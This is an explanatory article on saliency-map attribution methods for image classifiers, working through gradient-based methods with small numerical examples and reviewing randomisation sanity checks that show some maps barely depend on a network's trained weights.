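# The limits of saliency maps as explanations of neural networks

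## What is a saliency map?

A saliency map is a heatmap meant to show how much each element of a neural network's input mattered for one particular output. Most saliency maps are made for images. For example, when a network labels a photograph "gazelle", a program computes a score for every pixel and displays the scores as a second picture, in which bright areas mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Saliency maps are also called sensitivity maps or pixel attribution maps, and an attribution method is any procedure that produces such scores from a model and an input. The maps are appealing because a modern classifier contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision by reading them directly.

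### The classifier and the question

A network receives an image as a list of numbers x, one per pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights W, sums the results, adds a constant b (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A two-layer network with no ReLU after its last layer computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and a deeper network repeats the pattern. In convolutional networks, many layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

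The last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the correct class usually has the highest logit, so whatever the network has learned is stored in those weights and biases.

A user looking at one of a network's answers wants to know "which features mattered, and by how much?" (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Most methods apply this question to a logit rather than a probability. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to avoid this when they generated images to match a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

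*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many lists of scores for the input features are possible, because there is one unknown score per feature and only one output to constrain them all. Every method adds its own assumptions to pick one list.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Write S(x) for the logit of the class that needs explaining. The gradient map is its derivative with respect to each pixel:

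∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

A saliency map shows the pixels where a tiny change would move the logit most. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight is a natural measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in a single pass, working layer by layer from the output back to the input.

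Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to coincide with the object, and to some extent they did. A program that used the maps to locate objects had an error of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The winner's error was 29.9 per cent, but the network behind the maps had been trained only on class labels, not object locations.

Sensitivity is a different thing from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with money. Suppose that capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, and anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should follow them. If the investor has put in 100,000 dollars and 1,000 dollars respectively, though,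 the final capital is 115,000 dollars, and 105,000 of it comes from the investment with the smaller derivative. Gradient times input has the purpose of measuring contributions of this kind:

xᵢ × ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the pictures sharper, which is why it was first proposed. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, cautioned that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since a black-white edge in the input can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient map has none. They also noted that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

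Both methods depend only on how the function behaves near the input, and a function can be flat there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the gradient map and gradient times input both give x a score of zero, even though the output depends only on x.

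Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, has the purpose of dividing the whole change in output since some neutral starting point among the input's elements. It needs a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of signal, for images usually an all-black picture, and it averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to the change in the output, S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral using 20 to 300 points along the line. The black-ball problem remains, since a pixel that equals its baseline value still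 scores zero.

### A two-pixel example

A classifier with no hidden layers might take an image with two pixels, a and b, and compute the logit f = 3a − 2b. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, then f = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

The gradient is (3, −2), whatever the image. Gradient times input is (0.5 × 3, 1 × −2) = (1.5, −2), and these two scores sum to −0.5, the logit itself. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), the derivative is the same at every point of the path, averaging changes nothing, and the scores are again (1.5, −2). Ancona and colleagues proved that this agreement holds for every linear model. (The formula for this case in Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, has an extra factor of one half. That is a slip: it would make the scores 0.75 and −1, which sum to −0.25, while the output changes by −0.5.)

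Even in a model this small, the ranking of the pixels depends on the method. Pixel a has the larger magnitude in the gradient map, while b does in the other two. Both rankings are correct, because the logit is more sensitive to a but b contributed more to the logit's value.

### Methods for a cleaner picture

On real photographs the gradient map tends to look like static, with bright specks in places that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates over distances too small to matter. They moved an image by an amount of noise too faint to see, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably while the network's classification stayed correct. The purpose of their method, SmoothGrad, is to average these fluctuations away. It adds random noise to n copies of the image and takes the mean of their maps:

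(1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the gradient map or any other method that starts from gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that about 50 copies, with noise at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, gave the most pleasing results. They judged the maps by eye because they had no known answers to compare them with. They acknowledged that the specks may instead faithfully reflect what the network does. In the two-pixel example the gradient doesn't vary, so SmoothGrad returns (3, −2).

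Guided Backpropagation changes the derivative calculation itself. During ordinary backpropagation a signal R travels from the logit towards the image, and at each ReLU it continues only if that unit was active (had a positive output) when the network processed the image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a condition, that the arriving signal must be positive as well:

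R below the ReLU = R above it, if the unit was active and R > 0; otherwise 0

Guided Backpropagation is meant to give a sharp picture of the image parts that excite a unit, without those that inhibit it. Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is not a true gradient. If we put a ReLU behind each pixel of the example, so that f = 3 · ReLU(a) − 2 · ReLU(b), the logit and the gradient at (0.5, 1) do not change. But Guided Backpropagation gives (3, 0) because it sets the negative signal of −2 to zero at b's ReLU, so the map omits b, the pixel that did most to determine the logit.

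Grad-CAM works at a coarser level, and its purpose is to show which region of the image supports a class. It uses the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer, each a grid with far fewer cells than the image has pixels. The method averages the derivative of the logit over all Z cells of a feature map to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

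weight αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S / ∂Aᵏ(cell), summed over all cells

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ), summed over all feature maps

The Grad-CAM map, enlarged to the size of the image, appears as a soft blob over an object. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map to combine Grad-CAM's regional emphasis with fine detail.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backward layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. Ancona and colleagues show that a common variant is equivalent to gradient times input when all the network's nonlinearities are ReLUs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all the orders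 in which the features could be added. SHAP needs a rule for representing absent features, much as Integrated Gradients needs a baseline.

Methods that agree on linear models can disagree on other functions, even when their scores sum to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the entire output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each variable one half, because the output rises only after both variables have been changed from their baseline values to their input values, and each is changed second in half of the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result is somewhat subjective, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

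### Absolute values or signed colours

Most of these methods produce positive and negative scores, which can be displayed with or without their sign. An absolute-value display shows only the size of each score, usually as brightness. Simonyan and colleagues did this, and for colour images they kept the largest of each pixel's three values. A signed, or diverging, display uses two colours, often red for pixels that raise the logit and blue for pixels that lower it. The colour convention varies, and Sundararajan and colleagues use red for positive scores in one figure and for negative scores in another. Grad-CAM maps have no negative scores to display, because the method's last step removes them.

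Dropping the sign of a gradient can be reasonable, because the sign can reflect lighting and contrast more than evidence for a class. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background would produce a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background would produce a positive one. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign does carry information about the class.

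Taking the absolute values of the scores hides evidence against the class. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to examine an eye scan in which the rims of lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones. This suggested to them that the network concentrates on the boundary. A map of absolute values would lose that clue because it would highlight both the rims and the interiors.

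Whether a map keeps signs or uses absolute values also affects how it compares with other maps. Suppose a second network computes −3a + 2b, the negative of the first. At the same image, its gradient-times-input scores are (−1.5, 2), while the first network's are (1.5, −2). These maps have opposite signs everywhere, but in absolute values both are (1.5, 2). Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from trained and randomised networks in both ways, and part of the later argument over their results is about which comparison is appropriate. They also rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before display, which makes maps easy to compare by eye but discards the total that Integrated Gradients is designed to preserve.

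### Two demands on a map

Whichever method and display a user picks, the map has to depend on what the model learned. What the model learned is stored in its weights, so a map that would look the same with different weights cannot help anyone find a fault in the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from some popular methods barely change when random numbers replace the weights. Looking at the maps is not a reliable way to catch this problem. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to favour explanations that match their expectations, and a map that neatly outlines the bird in a photograph matches what people expect.

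A reader also has to be able to draw a correct conclusion from the map, and dependence on the weights does not guarantee that. The gradient map of the two-pixel classifier, (3, −2), consists entirely of learned weights, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that a contributed more than b to the score of −0.5.

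## Do the maps change when the trained weights are randomised?

For some popular methods, the maps hardly change. Adebayo and colleagues tested the requirement that a map depend on the learned weights. They computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, then computed maps for the same images and compared the two sets. The randomised network has the same layers in the same order, but nothing from the training data remains in it. If a method gives the same map for both networks, that map cannot contain anything the network learned.

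The idea comes from statistics, where researchers compare a real result with results from deliberately scrambled data. It is practical here because it works without a correct map for comparison, and nobody knows what the correct map would look like for a photograph and a network with millions of weights.

### Two ways to scramble a network

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier for ImageNet photographs. Its five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 93.9 per cent of test images. The other networks were small. One kind had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 1,024 units, and the other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the layer below. Adebayo's team trained both kinds on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes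 in the same format. On the digits, the convolutional network was 99.2 per cent accurate and the perceptron was 98.7 per cent accurate.

Cascading randomisation replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the top with the layer that computes the logits and moving down one layer at a time until the whole network is random. Inception v3 consists of blocks that each contain several filters of different sizes, so Adebayo and colleagues randomised it block by block, in 17 steps, and computed a new map after each step. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

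Randomising the top layer, the first step, is enough to destroy the classifier. One of the example photographs shows a junco, a small bird. After this step, the former junco logit is an arbitrary mixture of the features below it and has nothing to do with juncos. A map that explains the answer "junco" should look different from this point on.

A separate experiment randomised the weights of one layer at a time and left the others as trained. This shows which layers a method's maps depend on.

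### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues needed to compare the maps numerically as well as by eye, so they used four metrics. The results are hard to follow without knowing what each one measures.

Two of the measures are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The signed version ranks the scores as they are, so strongly negative pixels come last. The unsigned version ranks their absolute values, so strongly negative pixels rank as high as strongly positive ones.

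The signed and unsigned rank correlations can differ widely. Suppose a map of four pixels has the scores (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomisation and (4, 3, −2, −1) afterwards. The magnitudes are the same but two signs have flipped, so the unsigned correlation is 1 and the signed correlation is only 0.2.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) moves a small window, 5 pixels wide in these experiments, across both maps and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. The last measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, counts how often brightness changes in each direction within a cell, and correlates the counts for the two maps. The correlation is high when the maps have edges running the same way in the same places. The researchers used SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet maps, because both measures suit natural images better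 than digits and clothes.

The maps of 50 ImageNet images were compared with pure noise to establish what a low similarity value is. For the gradient map, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. The highest value overall was 0.078, for the HOG similarity of two noise images. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore far above what unrelated noise produces. But noise is an easy standard to beat, because two maps of the same photograph may share the outline of its subject for many reasons. The comparison also gives no value for two different but equally faithful maps of one image.

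### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues also give a medical example, an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from bone X-rays. They computed Guided Backpropagation maps of one X-ray for the trained network and for a completely random one, and found the two maps virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist could therefore find the random network's map as convincing as the trained network's.

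In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the junco remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this resemblance to the original maps, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The same pixels kept large scores, but whether a score was positive or negative became arbitrary. In an absolute-value display, a user would see a bird with either the trained or the randomised weights and have no hint that anything was wrong. A signed display would show the red and blue scrambled, but this is easy to miss when the shape is still there.

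Randomising a single layer gave similar results. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, whichever layer was randomised, and maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the structure of the image.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient map and Grad-CAM pass and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The verdict on the two guided methods is solid, but whether another method passes or gives a mixed result depends a lot on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of the gradient map, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients coincide, so all three pass equally well by that measure. Only the measures that respond to the outline separate them. In SSIM, Grad-CAM clusters with the two guided methods at the high-similarity end of the plot, so it would fail if SSIM were the only measure. Its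 similarity may be high because two soft blobs on an empty background agree in most of the small windows that SSIM compares, wherever the blobs are.

### Shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an extreme case, since nobody would deploy one. The label randomisation test instead uses a network that has been trained but has learned nothing useful. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They trained networks on the shuffled data until the networks gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can only do this by memorising the images one by one, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

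They explain the purpose of the test with an imaginary hospital. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations did not change, the explanations could not have been about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed, and their highlighted areas became more disconnected. In gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps, the signs changed but the digit remained clearly visible. This effect was particularly strong on MNIST, where background pixels are zero and so always score zero. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could well mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

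Guided Backpropagation did a little better with shuffled labels than with random weights. Its maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The experiment supports the claim that a person looking at the map would probably not notice that the labels had been nonsense. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that some methods are independent of the process that generated the data. The experiment used only small greyscale pictures, because the team did not retrain Inception v3 on shuffled labels.

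### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no training data and no neural network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps for Inception v3, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar by SSIM, and they also changed least when the weights were randomised.

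They then multiplied a photograph by its edge picture, which blacks out everything except the edges. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps for this image as for the original. Most of what these methods display seems to be available from the photograph's edges alone.

A saliency map that looks like an edge picture may still be faithful, because the network may really rely on edges. The comparison is damaging because an edge picture of a bird looks to a viewer like a good explanation of the answer "junco", even though no network produced it. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias, and they suggest that some saliency methods may in effect be doing ordinary image processing, such as edge detection or noise removal.

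### What a failure rules out and a pass leaves open

A method whose maps do not change when the weights are randomised is unsuitable for debugging, because any fault the network has learned is in the weights. Similarly, a method whose maps do not depend on the training labels cannot help find mislabelled examples.

The argument applies only to tasks that depend on the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map that does not depend on the weights may still depend on the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. Such a map could be somewhat useful to someone who only wants to know what the architecture contributes. But people who look at a heatmap of their classifier nearly always want to know about the trained network.

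Passing the weight randomisation test is much weaker evidence about a method than failing it. A method can pass just by reacting to the weights, whether or not its maps reflect the network's computation. For example, a program could use the weights to seed a random-number generator and display the resulting noise as a heatmap. Any change in the weights would produce a completely different picture, so the program would pass with a similarity close to zero, even though its heatmaps would be worthless as explanations. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as checks to run before using a method, and explicitly not as a verdict on existing ones. Later researchers have also disputed whether the comparison is fair to every method.

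### Object detectors

The test takes little computation, and other researchers have since applied it to new kinds of networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) studied networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They tested four saliency methods (Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each) on three detectors trained on everyday photographs (Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0). They examined maps for both the object's name and the position of its box.

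Padmanabhan and colleagues computed SSIM and also scored the maps by eye on six criteria. For instance, a method lost points if the randomised detector's maps still looked like edge pictures, and gained points if their texture changed. The highest possible total was 7. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Integrated Gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same detectors. The researchers conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method.

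Guided Backpropagation behaves as it does on EfficientDet-D0 because the model has no ReLUs. The method differs from an ordinary gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, so here the two produce the same maps. On Faster R-CNN, randomised weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. Two checkerboards score as similar on SSIM, even though the centre of the pattern had moved across the image, so the high score reflected a similarity unrelated to the object.

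The scores come from only 15 randomly chosen images, and a different team might have scored them differently. Padmanabhan and colleagues also contradict themselves. In their discussion they say that all the methods pass the weight randomisation test, but in their conclusion they say that only EfficientDet-D0 gives maps that pass. They ran the label randomisation test on a single detector, an SSD trained to find marine debris, and judged that no method failed it, although for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture. The study does establish that a method's result on one network cannot be assumed to hold for another.

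### Tests from 2026

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, ran the test on their own methods. They rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights, and apply existing attribution methods to the rewritten version. SplitLRP is layer-wise relevance propagation on this version, and SplitCAM is related to Grad-CAM. They randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG16, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, and averaged the similarities over 566 images. They know of published criticism of top-down randomisation and treat the test as a supplementary check.

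| Method | HOG | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SplitLRP (4 variants) | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| SplitCAM (6 variants) | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.73 | 0.15 to 0.32 |

SplitLRP ranks the pixels in almost exactly the same order whether or not the top of the network is random. So does Deconvolution, an older method from which Guided Backpropagation was developed. Zimmermann and Loho report this result for SplitLRP, their own method, and attribute it to the absence of negative weights, which lets the numbers grow so large on the way through the network that the last layers make almost no difference to the map. Only SSIM shows a clear change.

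The paper is less careful with SplitCAM, which it describes as more dependent on the learned weights than all the existing methods tested. The SSIM values support this claim, but the HOG values contradict it, since SplitCAM scores 0.72 or higher and the three gradient-based methods in the table score 0.31 or lower. In rank correlation, the best SplitCAM variant does about as well as gradient times input, and the worst does much worse. The table also covers randomisation of only the top three layers, with the convolutional layers keeping their trained weights. A similarity near 1 therefore shows that SplitLRP ignores the top of the network, but not how it would react to a completely random network.

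In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise plant diseases from photographs of leaves, and it classified 99.4 per cent of the test images correctly. They then randomised its weights in stages, from the classifier layer down, until the whole network was random, and measured the rank correlation of each new map with the original. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was still 0.75 after the classifier layer was randomised and 0.81 after the next block. It fell to 0.32 when the randomisation reached further blocks, and to 0.26 when the whole network was random. For Grad-CAM, it fell to 0.39 at the first step and ended at 0.18.

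Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of its map. The first conclusion is fair, but the second goes too far. The correlation was 0.81 when most of the network was still trained, and the resemblance mostly disappeared once those layers were randomised too. So the maps depend on the features the network learned in its lower and middle layers, and very little on how the top layers turn those features into a diagnosis. That is still a serious defect for a farmer who wants to know why the answer was "apple scab" and not "black rot". The sample is also narrow, with only 40 images, all of apple leaves.

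The test changed how Saini and Manikandan read another of their results. The brightest point of the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in more than 60 per cent of the images, about twice as often as for Grad-CAM. They warn against counting this in SmoothGrad's favour, because diseased spots stand out in colour and texture, and a method that mainly follows the image would highlight them anyway.

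Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, used a different kind of map. Their program searches for a small change to a road scene that shifts the network's output by a set amount, and the map shows how much each pixel had to change. For a network that predicts the steering angle, they randomised the weights from the output inward. The rank correlation with the original map fell as low as 0.44 partway through, then rose to 0.56 when the whole network was random.

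They take this as evidence that the map depends substantially on the trained weights, and they attribute the remaining similarity to the geometry of the input. That reading is generous, because a network that has learned nothing about driving still reproduces more than half of the rank correlation, while in the crop study the fully random network left only 0.18 to 0.26. There is no agreed threshold for settling this, because Adebayo and colleagues never set one and each later team has decided for itself what counts as a large drop. The result applies only to the steering network. For two other outputs, the drivable area and the lane lines, the maps of the randomised network became nearly constant. A constant map does not rank pixels, so the rank correlation is undefined, even though going blank is about as large a change as a map can undergo.

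### Beyond convolutional networks

Apart from the multilayer perceptrons tested in 2018, the networks in these tests are convolutional. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. The results may not carry over to them. Most vision transformers contain no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation should reduce to the plain gradient on them, as it did on EfficientDet-D0. Its failure in these tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves on vision transformers.

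Different architectures may also rely on different parts of an image. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a small set of pixels that is sufficient to preserve a network's output when blurred and distorted content replaces the rest of the picture. The procedure preserved outputs about equally well for vision transformers and convolutional networks, but the sufficient pixels were often in different places. A saliency method that has passed the randomisation test on VGG16 therefore needs to be tested again on any transformer it is used to explain.

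## Why can a map look right when the network has learned nothing?

Much of what a viewer recognises in a saliency map can come from the photograph rather than the network. A network with random weights still receives the picture of the junco, and the calculations used by several popular methods copy the bird's outline into the map. Each method does this differently, so a fix for one may not help another. The plain gradient copies less of the image, but it can change completely while all the network's outputs stay the same.

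### Multiplication by the image

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so a black pixel encoded as 0 scores zero whatever the network's weights are. For a given image, every network's map is therefore blank wherever the image is black.

An image with eight pixels, four black and four white, is enough to show the effect. Call the image x, and let u and v be the gradients of two unrelated networks:

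x = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1)

u = (2, −1, 1, −2, 1, −2, 2, −1)

v = (2, −1, −1, 2, −2, −1, 1, 2)

The rank correlation between u and v is 0, whether it uses the signed scores or their absolute values. Multiplying both by the image gives:

x × u = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −2, 2, −1)

x × v = (0, 0, 0, 0, −2, −1, 1, 2)

The signed correlation is still 0, because the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and the other four scores are unrelated. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to 0.78, because it moves the zeros to the bottom of both rankings. Tied pixels share their average rank, so every 0 has rank 2.5, every 1 has rank 5.5 and every 2 has rank 7.5. The mean rank is 4.5, so the deviations are −2, 1 and 3. To calculate the correlation, we multiply the two maps' deviations at each pixel, add the products and divide by the sum of squared deviations, which is 36 for each map. Each of the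 four black pixels adds (−2) × (−2) = 4 and each of the four white pixels adds 1 × 3 = 3. The total is 28, and 28/36 = 0.78.

The correlation is high only because both maps separate the white pixels from the black ones, and that separation comes from the image, not from the networks. On the white pixels alone, the magnitudes never match, since each map has a 1 wherever the other has a 2.

The effect grows with the black area. Suppose a share p of a large image is black and the gradients at the other pixels are random and independent. The absolute rank correlation is then about 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²), which is 0.86 for a half-black image and 0.98 for one that is 80 per cent black. Images of handwritten digits on a black background are mostly black.

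Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a real image by two vectors of random numbers and found that the image's structure dominated the products, especially when the image contained many zeros. This explains the result on Inception v3, where the signed correlation dropped to zero almost at once but the bird stayed visible. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, so it behaves the same way.

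The way a program stores the image also affects which pixels go blank. If black is −1 and white is 0, the eight-pixel image becomes (−1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A change in the first layer's biases can compensate exactly, so the network gives the same answers and has the same gradient u. Gradient times input is now (−2, 1, −1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the white half is blank instead of the black half. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with two MNIST networks that computed the same function from differently encoded digits. The plain gradient gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. Integrated Gradients with a black image as its baseline gave identical maps, because the difference between a pixel and black is the same in both encodings.

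The gradients of a trained network aren't random numbers, though. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the image doubles every logit, and in general S(λx) = λS(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ, at λ = 1, gives:

Σ xᵢ × ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ = S(x)

The scores sum to the logit, so a high logit requires a gradient that is partly aligned with the image. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, estimate this alignment on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It is about 0.01 between two unrelated random vectors with 10,000 entries, and 0.1 to 0.2 between an image and the gradient for a trained network's predicted class. Training therefore affects these maps, but only weakly. When they gave a trained digit classifier a picture of a 3, the 3 was also clearly visible in the maps for the other digits.

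Gupta and Arora's remedy is to compare each pixel's scores across classes. A pixel keeps its positive score for the predicted class only if no other class gives it a higher score, and it keeps a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. The method sets all other pixels to zero. In a random network with k classes, each pixel has about a 1/k chance of keeping its score, so the map should be nearly empty. Gupta and Arora got nearly empty maps when they re-initialised any layer of VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG16.

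The method passes the weight randomisation test, but passing is not evidence that it keeps the right pixels. Competition can also delete a pixel that contributed a lot to the predicted class just because it contributed slightly more to another class.

### Edges from the convolution

Photographs of birds contain few perfectly black pixels, and outlines can appear in a map even when it isn't multiplied by the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed the simplest network in which this happens. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter across a greyscale picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results.

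Each pixel away from the border lies in nine of the filter's windows, and in each window a different one of the nine weights multiplies it. A window affects the output only if its ReLU is on, meaning that the filter's result there is positive. The derivative is therefore:

∂(output)/∂(pixel) = sum of the pixel's weights in those of its nine windows that are on

The brightness of the pixel does not appear in this formula. All that matters is which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on.

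A strip of pixels and a filter with three weights show what follows. Take four dim pixels next to four bright ones, (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5), and the arbitrary filter (2, −3, 2), and assume that the strip continues unchanged at both ends. In the dim part the filter gives 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and in the bright part 10 − 15 + 10 = 5, so the ReLUs are on in both. The one exception is the window centred on the first bright pixel, where the result is 2 − 15 + 10 = −3. A pixel whose three windows are all on has a derivative of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the three pixels in the window that is off each lose one weight from that sum. The gradient map is:

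(1, 1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1, 1)

The dim and bright areas have the same score, and only the edge between them stands out. The filter (−1, 3, −1) gives the map (1, 1, 2, −2, 2, 1, 1, 1), which has different numbers but marks the same edge. Some filters miss some edges. A filter with only positive weights would be active at every position here, so its map would be uniform.

This derivation explains how untrained filters can produce outlines, but it covers only one layer and one filter. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen when convolutional layers are stacked. The gradient maps of deep networks do change when the weights are randomised, so the mechanism cannot fully explain them. An important difference is that the small network adds up its ReLU outputs, giving each a weight of +1, whereas the later layers of a real network have both positive and negative weights.

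### How Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the image

Guided Backpropagation removes negative signals during the backward pass, and this is enough to approximately recover the input image from an untrained network. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the logits. All its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. They proved that, with sufficiently many filters, the network's Guided Backpropagation map approximates the input image, whichever class the user asks about. The true gradient of the same network approaches random noise.

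To see why, consider a single patch of the image and all the filters that look at it. Only filters that fire, meaning those with a positive result on the patch, pass anything back. If w is a filter and V is the weight that connects its output at this position to the logit, then:

what the gradient returns for the patch = sum of V × w over the filters that fire

V is negative as often as positive, so the filters tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive values of V. These values are unrelated to the filters, so the result is close to a positive multiple of the average of the filters that fire.

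That average resembles the patch. Any filter is the sum of a part that points in the same direction as the patch, or the opposite one, and a remainder at right angles to it. A filter fires only when the first part points the same way as the patch, so this part doesn't cancel when the firing filters are averaged. The remainder has no influence on whether a filter fires, so among the firing filters it points one way as often as the other and averages out to zero.

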